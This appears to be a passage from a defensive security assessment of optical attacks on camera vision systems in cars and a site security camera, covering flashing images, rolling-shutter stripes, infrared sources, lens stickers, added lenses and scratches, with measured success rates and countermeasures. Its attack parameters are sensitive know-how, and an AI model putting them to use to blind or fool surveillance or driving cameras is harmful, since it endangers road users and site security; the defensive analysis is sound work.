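The best evidence that false images can affect a production car comes from an experiment with a screen rather than a projector. Feldman, Shams and colleagues describe how members of their group had earlier inserted a stop sign into a digital roadside advertisement for a fraction of a second, causing a Tesla Model X on Autopilot to stop in the middle of the road. A screen produces its own light, so it doesn't have to illuminate a distant surface as a projector does. This group's attacks with brief false images are among the four that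 Kühr and colleagues rated 5.

Software that waits for several consecutive detections would ignore such a brief image, but it would also respond more slowly to real signs, and an attacker could show the image for longer. Kühr and colleagues report that training the model on images with added light can improve its resistance to laser beams. This training mainly prepares the model for patterns like those in its training data.

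### Making a rolling shutter record stripes

The attacker can produce stripes that only the camera records by modulating the light that falls on an object or by aiming a modulated light at the camera.

Köhler and colleagues derived how wide each stripe becomes. In simplified form:

rows affected ≈ (exposure time + length of the light pulse) ÷ delay between rows

On a sensor with 1,080 rows and a delay of 10 microseconds between rows, a pulse of 0.1 milliseconds produces a stripe about 30 rows high if the exposure is 0.2 milliseconds, as in strong sunlight. At 5 milliseconds the stripe covers 510 rows, almost half the frame. At 20 milliseconds the formula gives 2,010 rows, more than the frame contains, so the pulse brightens most or all of the picture instead of a narrow stripe. The yard camera is therefore less vulnerable to fine stripes at night, when it needs long exposures. By day the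 exposures are short enough for fine stripes, but the pulse has to be bright enough to show up in sunlight.

*Invisible Perturbations* (2020) used the first approach, lighting the object with modulated sources such as smart LED lamps. Köhler and colleagues describe this attack as limited to scenes with a single object, in an enclosed space where the attacker controls the lighting. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* applied the idea to road signs in 2024.

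Köhler and colleagues aimed a modulated laser at seven cameras, from cheap internet-connected models to semi-professional surveillance cameras, and produced stripes in the images from all of them. To measure the effect on detection, they recorded a large set of stripes from two of the cameras and added such distortions to existing driving and surveillance footage. With the most effective settings, the stripes hid up to 75% of the objects the detectors had found in the original footage. Because this test was partly simulated, the 75% figure does not correspond to any particular distance or lighting.

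The stripes disrupt detection because they add sharp edges, and detectors rely heavily on edges. They changed common measures of image distortion much less than blinding did, so an alarm based on overall picture quality could miss the attack. But the attacker cannot see the camera's output, so they cannot choose where the stripes fall. The stripes may hide many objects in a frame and miss the one that matters. They also often drift through the picture from frame to frame, because the pulses are not synchronized with the frames.

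Three changes to the camera can help:

- **Reading the rows in random order.** Kühr and colleagues mention this defence in their review. One pulse then affects scattered rows instead of a solid band. The added light remains in the image as noise, and most existing sensors cannot change their readout order.
- **Varying the start of each frame.** This disrupts attacks that need a stripe in a particular place. It should do little against Köhler and colleagues' attack, whose stripes already fall at random. Domeke and colleagues suggest similar variation against pulses aimed at HDR, but they did not test it.
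- **Using a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once.** This removes the stripes, but the sensor costs more and a pulse can still brighten the whole frame.

Köhler and colleagues also added a stripe detector, which they describe as accurate and lightweight, to the object detector's own network. It can warn that a frame is unreliable but cannot restore what the stripes covered. An operator should measure the stripe detector's false-alarm rate under the lamps at the site.

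### When emergency lights hide a vehicle

Light can defeat a detector even when nobody intends harm. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated flashing emergency lights after 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They first released the work as *EpileptiCar*, which covered five driver-assistance cameras, and later added a Tesla Model 3 and a car from an unnamed manufacturer.

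The researchers filmed a parked car with its emergency lights off and then on, and ran four open-source detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on the recordings. In the Tesla footage, confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off. With the lights on it fluctuated, and for three of the detectors it fell below 0.4. SSD's score was 0.03 in one frame. Many systems would discard a detection with such a low score and so briefly miss the car.

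The cause was flare that changed the car's colours in the image. With one set of lights, confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times per second. A light sensor showed that the lamps flashed at the same rate. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 21 metres during each cycle. Three tracking programs, which link detections from frame to frame, failed to fill the gaps.

The effect depended strongly on the lights and the surroundings. With blue lights, Faster R-CNN still gave the car a confidence of at least 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With red and blue lights, 20% of its scores fell below 0.4. In a separate test five metres from the car, the detector's lowest score was 0.59 in darkness and 0.95 in bright daylight.

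Existing flare-removal software did not solve the problem. Faster R-CNN's average confidence on videos of emergency vehicles was 0.63 without treatment and 0.59 with the best of four methods. These methods improve how a picture looks, which doesn't necessarily make it easier for a model to interpret.

Feldman and colleagues therefore built Caracetamol, which runs two detectors. The original detector processes the original frame, so the system still finds everything it normally would. A second copy, retrained on about 27,500 night images with artificial emergency lights, processes the frame after another network has removed the flare. The software then combines the results. The table gives average confidence on the test videos, and its last two columns are for the second copy, without and with flare removal.

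| Detector | Original | Retrained | Retrained, with flare removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Training on images with flare greatly improved Faster R-CNN, slightly improved YOLOv3, and made SSD worse unless the software also removed the flare. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that a remedy for one detector will work for another. The evaluation measured only confidence, so it does not show how often the system reports a car where there is none.

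The researchers did not test Caracetamol against an attacker who adapts to it. They argue that nobody can add a computed disturbance to emergency lighting. But an attacker could choose colours, positions and flash patterns that standard emergency lights don't have, or use a projector as in GhostImage.

Feldman and colleagues say they do not know whether this effect caused the Tesla crashes. They had no access to Tesla's detectors, and Tesla cars have also used radar and ultrasonic sensors. The US road-safety regulator told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to emergency flashing lights in some circumstances. A car maker therefore has good reason to test its cameras with emergency lights at night, even if it considers a deliberate attack unlikely.

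## Attacks with infrared light and on the infrared filter

Near-infrared light can dazzle a camera or change what it records without people nearby noticing. Whether this works depends mainly on the infrared-cut filter. An attacker can choose a camera without a filter, wait until a day-night camera moves its filter aside, or tamper with the filter.

### Why cameras record infrared light

Light frees electrons in silicon at wavelengths up to about 1,100 nanometres, whereas human vision fades out a little above 700. The upper limit of vision varies between people. Wang, Yao and colleagues surveyed 200 people for *I Can See the Light*, a 2021 security conference paper, and found seven who could see light beyond 780 nanometres and none who could see it beyond 900. A guard may therefore notice a dull red glow from some infrared lamps and nothing from others.

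The dyes in the colour filters over the pixels let some infrared through. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) explain in *Invisible Reflections* that it appears in a false colour, usually purple, magenta or orange. The colour depends on how much infrared reaches the red, green and blue pixels. At longer wavelengths the three dyes let through similar amounts, so the image looks washed out instead of tinted.

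In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) filmed a traffic sign with an infrared display in front of it, using the same type of sensor with and without an infrared-cut filter. Without the filter, two classifiers misread the sign in every image. With it, the display did not appear in the images, and both classifiers read the sign correctly every time. The test covered one type of sensor and one kind of infrared source. No filter blocks infrared completely, so a much stronger source might still be visible in the image.

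### Why some cameras have no filter, or move it

Moonlight and the light from halogen lamps and many other sources contain infrared as well as visible light. A camera without an infrared filter collects both, so it can use shorter exposures at night. Wang and colleagues also give cost as a reason for leaving out the filter, and estimated that it would raise the price of a car camera by 10% to 15%. A manufacturer buying in volume would probably pay less.

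Manufacturers seldom say whether their cameras have an infrared-cut filter, so it is hard to know how many vehicles are affected. Sato and colleagues, citing Wang and colleagues, name the Tesla Model 3 as a car whose cameras lack the filter. Anyone buying a camera system should ask whether each camera has one, and whether it is fixed or movable.

Security cameras often have a movable infrared filter. By day the filter sits in front of the image sensor and protects it from infrared light. When a light sensor or the image indicates darkness, a small motor moves the filter aside, the camera usually switches to black and white, and infrared lamps light the scene. At dawn the camera reverses these steps. The yard camera is therefore sensitive to infrared at night, when break-ins are most likely.

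### Infrared light aimed at a camera

*Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an early test in which infrared LEDs had no effect on a car camera, but laser beams aimed directly at it blinded it for about three seconds. A filter in the camera could explain why the LEDs had no effect.

Wang and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3, mainly at night. They put infrared LEDs in a model traffic light. The people present could not see a red signal, but the car's display showed one. With the strongest source, this worked at distances up to about 10 metres. The weakest sources had no effect at any distance.

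The researchers also created false objects. The car has three forward cameras, and they dazzled two of them while shining infrared light from a drone at the third. The display then showed two vehicles and a pedestrian, although there was only one vehicle ahead. The car displayed a warning when they dazzled all three cameras, but not when they dazzled two. A system with several cameras should therefore report the loss of each one separately.

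In an indoor car park, the same researchers disrupted a test vehicle that worked out its position by tracking distinctive points in its video. The vehicle mistook identical blinking infrared lamps for one another, and its calculated path became discontinuous and at one point left the ground. By the researchers' count, it needed six interventions in about 430 metres. The vehicle had no satellite signal to correct its position, so the result may not apply to open roads.

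Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that looks for each red light's reflection on the road. They argued that most surfaces absorb infrared, so the camera can detect the reflection of a visible lamp but not of an infrared one. Their detector scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the assumption fails for many surfaces. Security cameras with infrared lamps rely on people, walls and the ground to reflect infrared, and the researchers had to exclude car paint, road signs and mirrors.

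### Infrared patterns on traffic signs

Later studies put the infrared pattern on or in front of a sign, so the attacker doesn't have to follow a moving camera. Sato and colleagues reflected an infrared laser off real signs. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected a pattern with an ordinary infrared lamp. Kühr and colleagues used a spinning row of infrared LEDs, which looks almost transparent to a person but forms a bright shape during a long camera exposure.

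All three groups drove a camera without a filter towards a sign and counted the frames in which the software misread or missed it:

| Study | Infrared source | Speed | Frames with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | Laser reflected off the sign | 5–13 km/h | 80–100% |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Pattern projected onto the sign | 10–30 km/h | 80–99% |
| Kühr and colleagues | Spinning display in front of the sign | up to 10 km/h | 23–98% |

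These rates are mostly for classifiers that received an image already cropped to the sign. None of the three groups measured what a complete car would do.

**The laser study** used four cameras: two built for vehicles, a webcam and a general-purpose camera module. Indoors, the attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials on each of them. Placement mattered for the stop sign, where a randomly placed spot succeeded in at most 20% of trials. The attack worked with the laser up to 25 metres from the sign, but not beyond. Against YOLOv3, a general object detector, it worked at only one of four camera distances, the one for which the researchers had designed the pattern.

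Sato and colleagues ran their daytime tests at an average of 982 lux, about a fortieth of the noon level that Man and colleagues measured at a road junction. Sato and colleagues expect the attack to fail in strong sunshine unless the attacker uses a considerably more dangerous laser.

The projected pattern could make a classifier report a particular wrong sign, such as a lower speed limit. Outdoors, at about 1,000 lux, eight or nine of ten patterns produced the chosen speed limit, and all ten turned a stop sign into a speed limit sign. In one drive, the false reading appeared in 162 of 163 frames, so software that rejects flickering detections would not have caught it.

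Kühr and colleagues tested **the spinning display** on 12 models at 5 to 20 metres. At 5 metres it rarely affected how most models read a stop sign, but at 10 metres and beyond it fooled most of them. The attack does not work in bright daylight because the camera's exposure must last long enough to capture the whole shape. An infrared filter would not stop a version built with visible LEDs, and the researchers showed that blue, cyan and magenta versions also worked.

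### What the software defences achieved

Sato and colleagues first tried PatchCleanser, a defence that covers different parts of an image and checks whether the classifier's prediction stays the same. It works poorly on signs because covering one digit can change the speed limit shown. With the smaller of two mask sizes, it certified a wrong prediction for 54% of attacked images and 13% of clean ones.

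They then built a detector for speckle, the grainy pattern that laser light forms on a rough surface. By day it caught 96% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean images. At night it caught 92% and wrongly flagged 6.7%. In their introduction, they pair the daytime 96% with the night-time 6.7%, although these figures come from different tests. Each test had only 75 attacked and 75 clean images, so the night-time false-alarm rate represents five images.

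Zimmer and colleagues point out that an ordinary lamp produces no strong speckle, so this detector would miss their attack. Their own method counts the separate shapes on a sign, because the projected pattern adds many. It reduced the attack's success rate to 2% with a stationary camera and 25% in a moving car. They chose the thresholds using images from the same experiments, so the method may work less well with a new camera or type of sign.

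Kühr and colleagues looked for an excess of red and blue around saturated areas. Their detector caught 55% to 99% of attacked images, depending on the set-up, and raised two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images. At 30 frames per second, that rate would still mean a false alarm about every seven and a half minutes, so the software should wait for several suspicious frames before issuing a warning.

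None of these results shows how well the detectors resist an adaptive attacker. The filter is more dependable because it removes the infrared before the sensor records it.

### Infrared sources worn or placed near a face

There is less evidence for this case. Sato and colleagues describe *Invisible Mask*, a 2018 study in which infrared emitters inside a hat helped the wearer evade face recognition. They say earlier infrared attacks of this kind worked only at short distances. The hat is therefore more useful to an attacker standing close to a door camera than to one crossing a yard.

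Judging by how cameras work, infrared light on the skin probably changes the apparent colour and shading of the face, and a stronger source can saturate that part of the image. If the source faces the camera, auto-exposure may also darken the rest of the picture. A camera with its infrared filter in place should record little of this light.

The yard camera detects people rather than faces, so the person's legs and outline may still trigger an alert. A moving bright spot is also easy to notice in a night image. Staff can check whether the alert still works by having a colleague walk through the view with a small infrared lamp.

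### A filter that is missing, changed or stuck

The effect of a missing filter is well supported by Kühr and colleagues' comparison and by Sato and colleagues' study, in which at least one vehicle camera was vulnerable after the researchers removed its filter. The rest of this subsection is inferred from how cameras work, because these studies did not test tampering with an installed camera.

Removing or replacing the filter requires access to the inside of the camera, so a dishonest technician or supplier is a more likely culprit than a passer-by. Without the filter, plants and some dark fabrics would look unusually pale by day. The picture may also lose sharpness, because removing glass from the light path shifts the focus. Someone who can log in to the camera may not need to open it, since many models have a setting that forces day or night mode.

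An outsider might instead interfere with the switching between day and night modes. If a lamp shines on the light sensor at night, the camera may stay in day mode, with its filter in place and its infrared lamps off, and the yard would be almost black in the image. Covering the sensor by day could switch the camera to night mode, which moves the filter aside and lets infrared light in. A worn filter motor can produce the same symptoms, so an alarm should lead to an inspection before anyone assumes sabotage.

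### Checking the colour balance

Infrared reaches all three colour channels, but usually in different amounts. The ratios between channels reveal this better than brightness does, because a change in exposure or gain multiplies all three equally. Zimmer and colleagues modelled the effect on each channel as

value with infrared = visible value + ρ × visible red value

where ρ is a measured factor for that channel. It falls as daylight increases, because the infrared source then contributes a smaller share of the light.

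Suppose the yard camera has a grey panel in view, and ρ at dusk has the illustrative values 0.6 for red, 0.3 for green and 0.4 for blue. The last row is for ten times as much daylight, with an exposure that keeps the visible part of the signal at 100.

| Condition | Red | Green | Blue | Red ÷ green | Blue ÷ green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk, no added infrared | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
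| Dusk, infrared added | 160 | 130 | 140 | 1.23 | 1.08 |
| Brighter day, same infrared | 106 | 103 | 104 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

If the red ratio normally varies between 0.95 and 1.05, the check detects the infrared at dusk but misses it in brighter light, where the infrared also changes the picture less.

Automatic white balance can hide the change. It may multiply red by 0.81 and blue by 0.93, which makes the panel look grey again, so the monitor should use values from before white balance or log the correction factors. Saturation can also hide the change, because the ratios return to 1 when all channels reach 255, so Kühr and colleagues examined the edges of bright areas.

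The normal range of colour ratios has to be measured on the camera itself. Zimmer and colleagues measured the largest increase in red, while Sato and colleagues, using a different camera and light source, often measured it in blue. In Sato and colleagues' outdoor tests, the same camera recorded the laser spot as orange in bright surroundings and purple in dim ones. Sunsets, brake lights and coloured signs also shift the ratios, so a colour cast alone does not prove an attack.

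### Checking the filter's position

A day-night camera may report whether its filter is in place. The monitor can compare that report with the time of day, a separate measurement of the light and the picture. These combinations deserve attention:

| Reported position | Light at the site | Picture | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place | Daylight | Magenta or washed out | Filter missing, replaced or stuck aside; added infrared |
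| In place | Dark | Almost black | Lamp shining on the light sensor; forced day mode |
| Aside | Daylight | Black and white | Covered light sensor; forced night mode |
| Aside | Dark | Almost black, although the infrared lamps are on | Filter stuck in place; a cover that blocks infrared |

Some cameras report only the command they sent to the motor, so a jammed filter can appear to be working. The operator can test it at night by leaving the infrared lamps on and moving the filter in and out. The picture should darken and then recover. If it doesn't change, the filter is missing or stuck. (The monitor can also use the day-night signal to avoid false alarms at each switch, as a later section explains.)

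A reference target gives a more direct test by day. It needs a grey patch and two dark patches that look identical to people, one of which reflects infrared while the other absorbs it. The dark patches match in the image if the filter is working, but the infrared-reflecting patch looks lighter if the filter is missing. Site staff should photograph the target when they install the camera and after every service, and keep the target clean. The target does not reveal infrared light that falls elsewhere in the scene.

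### What remains possible at night

Most of these colour checks stop working when the camera switches to black and white. Even if the camera still provides colour data, its own infrared lamps distort the ratios. The infrared filter is also supposed to be out of the light path in this mode, so its position does not help detect an added infrared source. Insects, rain and a neighbour's security lamps can create bright areas that look suspicious.

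The operator can briefly switch off the camera's infrared lamps to see whether any bright areas remain. Any that do have another source, though it may be harmless. A sudden fall in exposure time or gain is another possible sign of an attack.

A stronger measure for the yard is to install white lighting and keep the filter in place all night. This blocks most infrared attacks and preserves the colour checks, but it uses more electricity and may annoy the neighbours. Visible light can also still blind the camera.

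A car cannot light the whole road this way. Its manufacturer has to weigh the better night vision of a camera without an infrared filter against the camera's exposure to infrared light. It could fit a filter to one of several cameras with overlapping views. A bright shape that appears only in the unfiltered images would then be a strong sign of infrared light.

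## Dirt, stickers and scratches on the lens

A smear or sticker on the dome was the only threat rated 5 in the yard's assessment. Rain and mud can also mark the dome without any attacker. The harm a mark does depends on how the lens images it and on whether someone designed it to cause a particular error.

### Why a small mark becomes a large blur

A camera focused on a distant scene cannot focus on its cover as well. Light from each distant point spreads across the whole opening of the lens before it converges on a pixel, so a speck on the cover blocks only part of it. The pixel becomes darker but still records the scene. The speck also blocks some of the light reaching many neighbouring pixels, so it appears as a wide, translucent spot with soft edges.

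For a camera focused far away, geometry gives the approximate size and strength of the spot:

width on the sensor ≈ (lens opening + mark) × focal length ÷ distance from mark to lens

share of light blocked at the centre ≈ (mark ÷ lens opening)²

The second formula applies to round, opaque marks no wider than the opening. Wider marks block all the light at the centre. Suppose the yard camera has a focal length of 6 millimetres, an opening of 3 and a sensor 6 millimetres wide:

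| Width of mark | Distance from lens | Width of spot in the picture | Light blocked at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 12 mm | 29% | 3% |
| 1 mm | 12 mm | 33% | 11% |
| 5 mm | 12 mm | 67% | 100% |
| 1 mm | 60 mm | 7% | 11% |

Halving the 1-millimetre speck makes its spot much fainter but only slightly smaller. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) likewise found in *Adversarial camera stickers* that, below a certain size, a smaller printed dot produced a more transparent spot of the same width. A mark on a windscreen or a large dome is further from the lens, so its spot is smaller and has sharper edges.

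A mark on the lens appears blurred, so it can only produce broad, soft shapes in the image. This limits attackers because most digital attacks rely on fine patterns that change from pixel to pixel.

A scratch blocks little light but scatters some of it. In ordinary light the effect is usually too weak to notice. When a headlamp or a reflection of the sun shines through the scratch, the scattered light can form a bright streak. The streak stays at the same angle but moves with the light source, so software that looks for marks that stay still while the road moves past could miss it.

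### What ordinary dirt and water do

Random soiling mostly removes information, and the loss can be severe. In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) recorded 100 seconds of video in each test condition with a camera mounted on the outside of a research vehicle. They then ran YOLOv4-tiny, a small object detector, on the frames. The detector found a pedestrian in 100% of frames in dry weather but only 8.3% in rain. When a jet of air blew drops off the lens, the rate in rain rose to 41.6%.

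The gain of 33 percentage points probably came from the cleaner lens, because the jet does not stop rain from falling between the camera and the pedestrian. Falling rain, poor light or drops that the jet left behind could explain the rest of the loss. The test used one camera, and a larger detector might perform better. Still, the detector missed the pedestrian in more than nine out of ten frames without any attacker involved.

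A windscreen camera usually has a wiper in front of it, while the yard camera may have nothing to clean its lens. The air system cost less than €100 and can serve several cameras. Sabry and colleagues describe water-repellent coatings as only a partial remedy, and sprays need to be reapplied often.

Developers can also add simulated dirt to existing images to test how much their model tolerates. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) provides driving images with scratches, blur from water, and dirt at three levels of severity, and makes the dirt more prominent over bright parts of the picture. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test framework for software that works out a robot's position from video, draws 15 to 150 soft-edged dark spots. It can combine them with rain or a cracked lens, which is useful because real cameras often face several problems at once.

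### Stickers that push a model towards one error

A designed pattern exploits what the model has learned. Li and colleagues had full access to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and computed the positions and colours of six small dots that would make it mistake one kind of object for another. They printed the dots on a transparent sticker and put it on a camera lens.

They filmed 1,000 frames for each of five pairs of classes. In one pair, the sticker was meant to make the classifier mistake a computer keyboard for a mouse. The classifier gave the intended wrong answer in 43% to 61% of frames, with an average of about 52%, and the right answer in only 27%. The 49.6% in the paper's abstract comes from a digital test with ten dots. The sticker's spots looked like dust in the image.

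Designed patterns can also mislead detectors. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, designed a sticker to hide stop signs from the detector YOLOv5 while leaving other objects visible. They compared it with a random pattern containing the same number of spots, and with plain coloured film:

| On the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Designed pattern | 42.3% | 21.5% |
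| Random pattern | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

The designed pattern hid twice as many stop signs as the random one but only slightly more of the other objects. An alarm based on the total number of detections could therefore miss the designed pattern. The films hid almost everything, which an operator would probably notice sooner. Even the random pattern hid about a fifth of all objects, so accidental dirt deserves attention too.

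The researchers used a webcam to film driving videos playing on a computer screen, so these rates may not hold on a road. In most scenes the detector found the stop sign, but late, which would leave a car less room to brake.

An attacker also has to balance how well the sticker works against how visible it is. In digital tests, Zolfi and colleagues measured average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false detections. With the faintest pattern, the score for stop signs was 93.9%, close to the 95.2% without a sticker. With the most opaque pattern, it fell to 36.6%, but the score for other objects fell too, to 70.5%.

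Attackers may not need access to the exact model they target. In a digital test, the pattern computed for YOLOv5 also reduced Faster R-CNN's stop-sign score from 94.3% to 54.5%. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) describes a translucent patch optimised without access to the detector's internals.

Sometimes a plain colour is enough to cause a specific error. Zolfi and colleagues put cyan film over the front camera of a Tesla Model X, and its display showed a red traffic light as green. Red film hid a stop sign. They demonstrated each effect but did not measure how often it occurs. Film over the whole lens tints the entire picture, so the colour-balance checks described earlier should reveal it.

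### A display that changes its pattern

A sticker on the lens shows the same pattern whatever is in front of the car. In *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, Han, Chan and colleagues (2023) replaced the sticker with EvilEye, a device that overlays light from a small display on the camera's view. A second sensor identifies the approaching traffic sign, and the display switches to a pattern prepared for that sign. On 1,000 routes sampled from a map of real signs, changing the pattern gave a much higher estimated attack success rate than using one pattern for all signs.

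Like other attacks that add light, this one weakens in bright surroundings. The table shows how often it fooled a sign classifier. SentiNet is a defence that looks for small areas of a picture that influence the classifier unusually strongly. The last column is for a classifier retrained on images with parts covered up.

| Light | No defence | SentiNet | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% |
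| 600 lux | 100% | 100% | 75.3% |
| 1,500 lux | 92.7% | 87.0% | 26.1% |
| 3,000 lux | 88.7% | 67.5% | 34.3% |

SentiNet probably did poorly because EvilEye's pattern is many dots spread over the picture, and no single dot is decisive. Retraining helped considerably in brighter light but not at all at 120 lux.

The paper also reports success rates above 80% at 60,000 lux, but only with a filter that darkened the scene before it reached the display. The researchers used model signs about 3 centimetres wide and fixed the camera's exposure and white balance. An ordinary camera would adjust both, which might make the patterns fail.

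EvilEye is also easier to find than a sticker. The prototype was slightly larger than a smartwatch, and its partly reflective glass passed only about half of the light from the scene. This loss of light should cause a sudden and lasting increase in exposure time or gain on a camera with auto-exposure.

### An added lens that shifts distances

Some driving software estimates distance from a single camera image, which researchers call monocular depth estimation. One image does not contain enough information to determine distance, so the model relies on clues such as the apparent size of a car. An extra lens in front of the camera changes that size. If size were the only clue, the model would report

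estimated distance = true distance × normal size in the image ÷ altered size

A car 12 metres away that appears at 80% of its normal size would then seem to be 15 metres away.

*Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) introduced this attack under the name LensAttack. *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) extended it and tested it on a phone camera and a research vehicle. With the phone, a model estimated the distance to a car 12 metres away as 12.7 metres without the lens and up to 16.7 metres with it. On the vehicle's camera, the same arrangement raised the estimate only from 11.7 to 12.3 metres.

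The model used other clues besides size to estimate distance. When the researchers digitally shrank part of an image to 60% of its original size, the model's estimate of the distance to a car rose only from 14.0 metres to 14.8, whereas the formula predicts 23.3.

The paper's "error rates" measure how far the car's distance estimate was from the distance the attacker intended, not from the true distance, so a lower rate means a more accurate attack. The rates were 11.48% for lenses that shrink objects and 29.84% for lenses that enlarge them.

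Zhou and colleagues also ran a driving simulation in which a car braked too late and hit the vehicle ahead. But they changed the simulator's correct distance data directly, instead of using a model to estimate distance from the altered image. The simulation therefore shows that a wrong distance can cause a crash, but it doesn't test how likely a lens is to produce that error.

The prototype was visible on the car, and the added lens often left part of the picture out of focus. Some lenses blurred the picture so much that an object detector failed to detect the car in it. Three existing blur-detection methods could distinguish the blurred area in a test image. Zhou and colleagues consider using other sensors one of the most effective defences, because radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) don't have to infer distance from an image.

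### SLASH: scratches that act when a light shines

Stickers and added lenses change every frame, so they can be detected at any time. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called SLASH, which uses scratches that have almost no effect until a bright, compact light shines through them. At night the light can come from the headlamps of the vehicle whose distance the camera is measuring, and by day it can be sunlight reflected off that vehicle's body. The attacker needs access to the camera only once, and the scratches look like ordinary wear.

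The streak changes the edges, shading and contrast that a depth model uses to estimate distance, and the model treats these changes as part of the scene.

#### Results on recorded driving scenes

He and colleagues first added simulated streaks to 892 images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings that includes lidar measurements. They searched by computer for scratches that would make a vehicle seem closer or farther away, and tested them on three depth models. Each scratch pattern had to work for a whole sequence of frames, because a real scratch cannot change as the car moves. The table shows the average change in estimated distance, as a percentage of the true distance:

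| Model | Time | Random scratches | Optimised to seem closer | Optimised to seem farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | Day | −3.0% | −20.3% | +14.3% |
| MonoDepth2 | Night | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | Day | −1.1% | −15.7% | +11.5% |
| md4all | Night | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | Day | −0.6% | −9.3% | +5.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | Night | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

For a car 20 metres away, a change of −32.4% reduces the estimated distance by about 6.5 metres. Random scratches usually had a much smaller effect than optimised ones, but for MonoDepth2 at night their average effect was nearly as large as that of scratches optimised to make vehicles seem farther away. Random scratches can shift the estimate in either direction, and these shifts partly cancel out in the average, so a single accidental scratch may cause a larger error than the average.

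An attacker has to scratch the lens before knowing which vehicles the camera will see. He et al. therefore tested the scratches on new scenes and vehicles at similar distances and angles. Between 24% and 92% of the effect remained, though the 92% comes from a small shift that fell from 6.9% to 6.3%. The most worrying case was md4all at night, where scratches that had made the original vehicles seem 31% farther away made new ones seem 28% farther away.

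#### Why object detectors were less affected

The researchers also tested three 3D object detectors, which mark each vehicle with a box and estimate its distance. The largest average shift in estimated distance was 8.5%. A dense depth model estimates a distance for every pixel, so a streak across a car can directly alter many of those estimates. A detector estimates one distance for the whole car and has learned how large cars usually are, which probably limits the effect of a local streak.

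Scratches can make a detector miss vehicles even when they barely change its distance estimates. By day, the detectors missed 6% to 8% of the vehicles they had found in the clean images. At night they missed fewer than 1%, but the computer search had penalised scratches that made the vehicle disappear. When the researchers tried scratches optimised for the depth models on the detectors at night, the detectors missed 13% to 52% of the vehicles, and the estimated distances of the others hardly changed.

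#### Tests with real scratches

For the physical tests, He and colleagues mounted two cameras one above the other, with a scratched cover on one and a clean cover on the other. They used scratches optimised on nuScenes, without adjusting them to the test site, and tried both acrylic and glass covers.

A car then drove towards the cameras. The effect was strongest between about 15 and 30 metres. In the strongest case, by day, md4all estimated that the car was about 20 metres away with the clean camera and about 26 with the scratched one. The 20 metres is not a surveyed distance. A driver-assistance system closing on that car at 50 kilometres per hour would cover the six-metre difference in about 0.4 seconds, but the researchers did not test how a vehicle would react.

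When the night test was repeated with the approaching car's lights off, the average difference between the cameras was only 0.1% for md4all and 1.6% for OVM3D, one of the 3D detectors. A scratched cover can therefore pass a test that includes no bright light. Small differences at night may also not be due to scratches, because two clean cameras disagreed by 3.3% with md4all and 5.7% with OVM3D.

In separate tests with a parked car, the largest shifts were about 11% by day and 17% at night, and only at certain angles. When the headlamps pointed straight at the cameras, OVM3D missed the car in every frame from the scratched camera but in only 6.1% of frames from the clean one. With high beams, it missed the car in every frame from both cameras, so the scratch was not the cause of those failures.

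These tests are evidence of a threat to cameras with an exposed lens or a cover close to it, such as the one in the yard. That camera's person detector doesn't need to estimate distances, but streaks from the headlamps of an arriving lorry could still hide someone. The tests did not include cameras behind a windscreen, where the glass is curved and further from the lens.

#### A second lens did not prevent the error

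A stereo camera calculates an object's distance from the difference between its positions in two images, which is larger for closer objects. He et al. placed a scratched cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other clean. Where the scratches caused a streak in the image, the camera reported a continuous surface about 2 metres away, although the real one was at 21 metres.

The error probably occurred because the stereo software matched parts of the streak in one image with unrelated details in the other. A reading of 2 metres instead of 21 means that the measured shift between the two views was about ten times too large. This demonstration used one scene, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. But a car that trusted the result could brake hard for an obstacle that doesn't exist. A stereo pair should therefore not count as two independent distance sensors.

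#### Why software did not neutralise the scratches

The researchers tried three kinds of defence with md4all on nuScenes. The table shows the shift that remained at night when the attack made vehicles seem farther away:

| Defence | Type | Remaining shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | | +23.0% |
| Flare7K++ | Flare removal | +21.5% |
| MFDNet | Flare removal | +19.6% |
| Zero-DCE | Brightening dark images | +22.6% |
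| Retinexformer | Brightening dark images | +15.9% |
| NAFNet | Noise removal | +22.2% |
| CLAHE | Contrast enhancement | +16.9% |
| Retraining with simulated scratches | Adversarial training | +20.2% |

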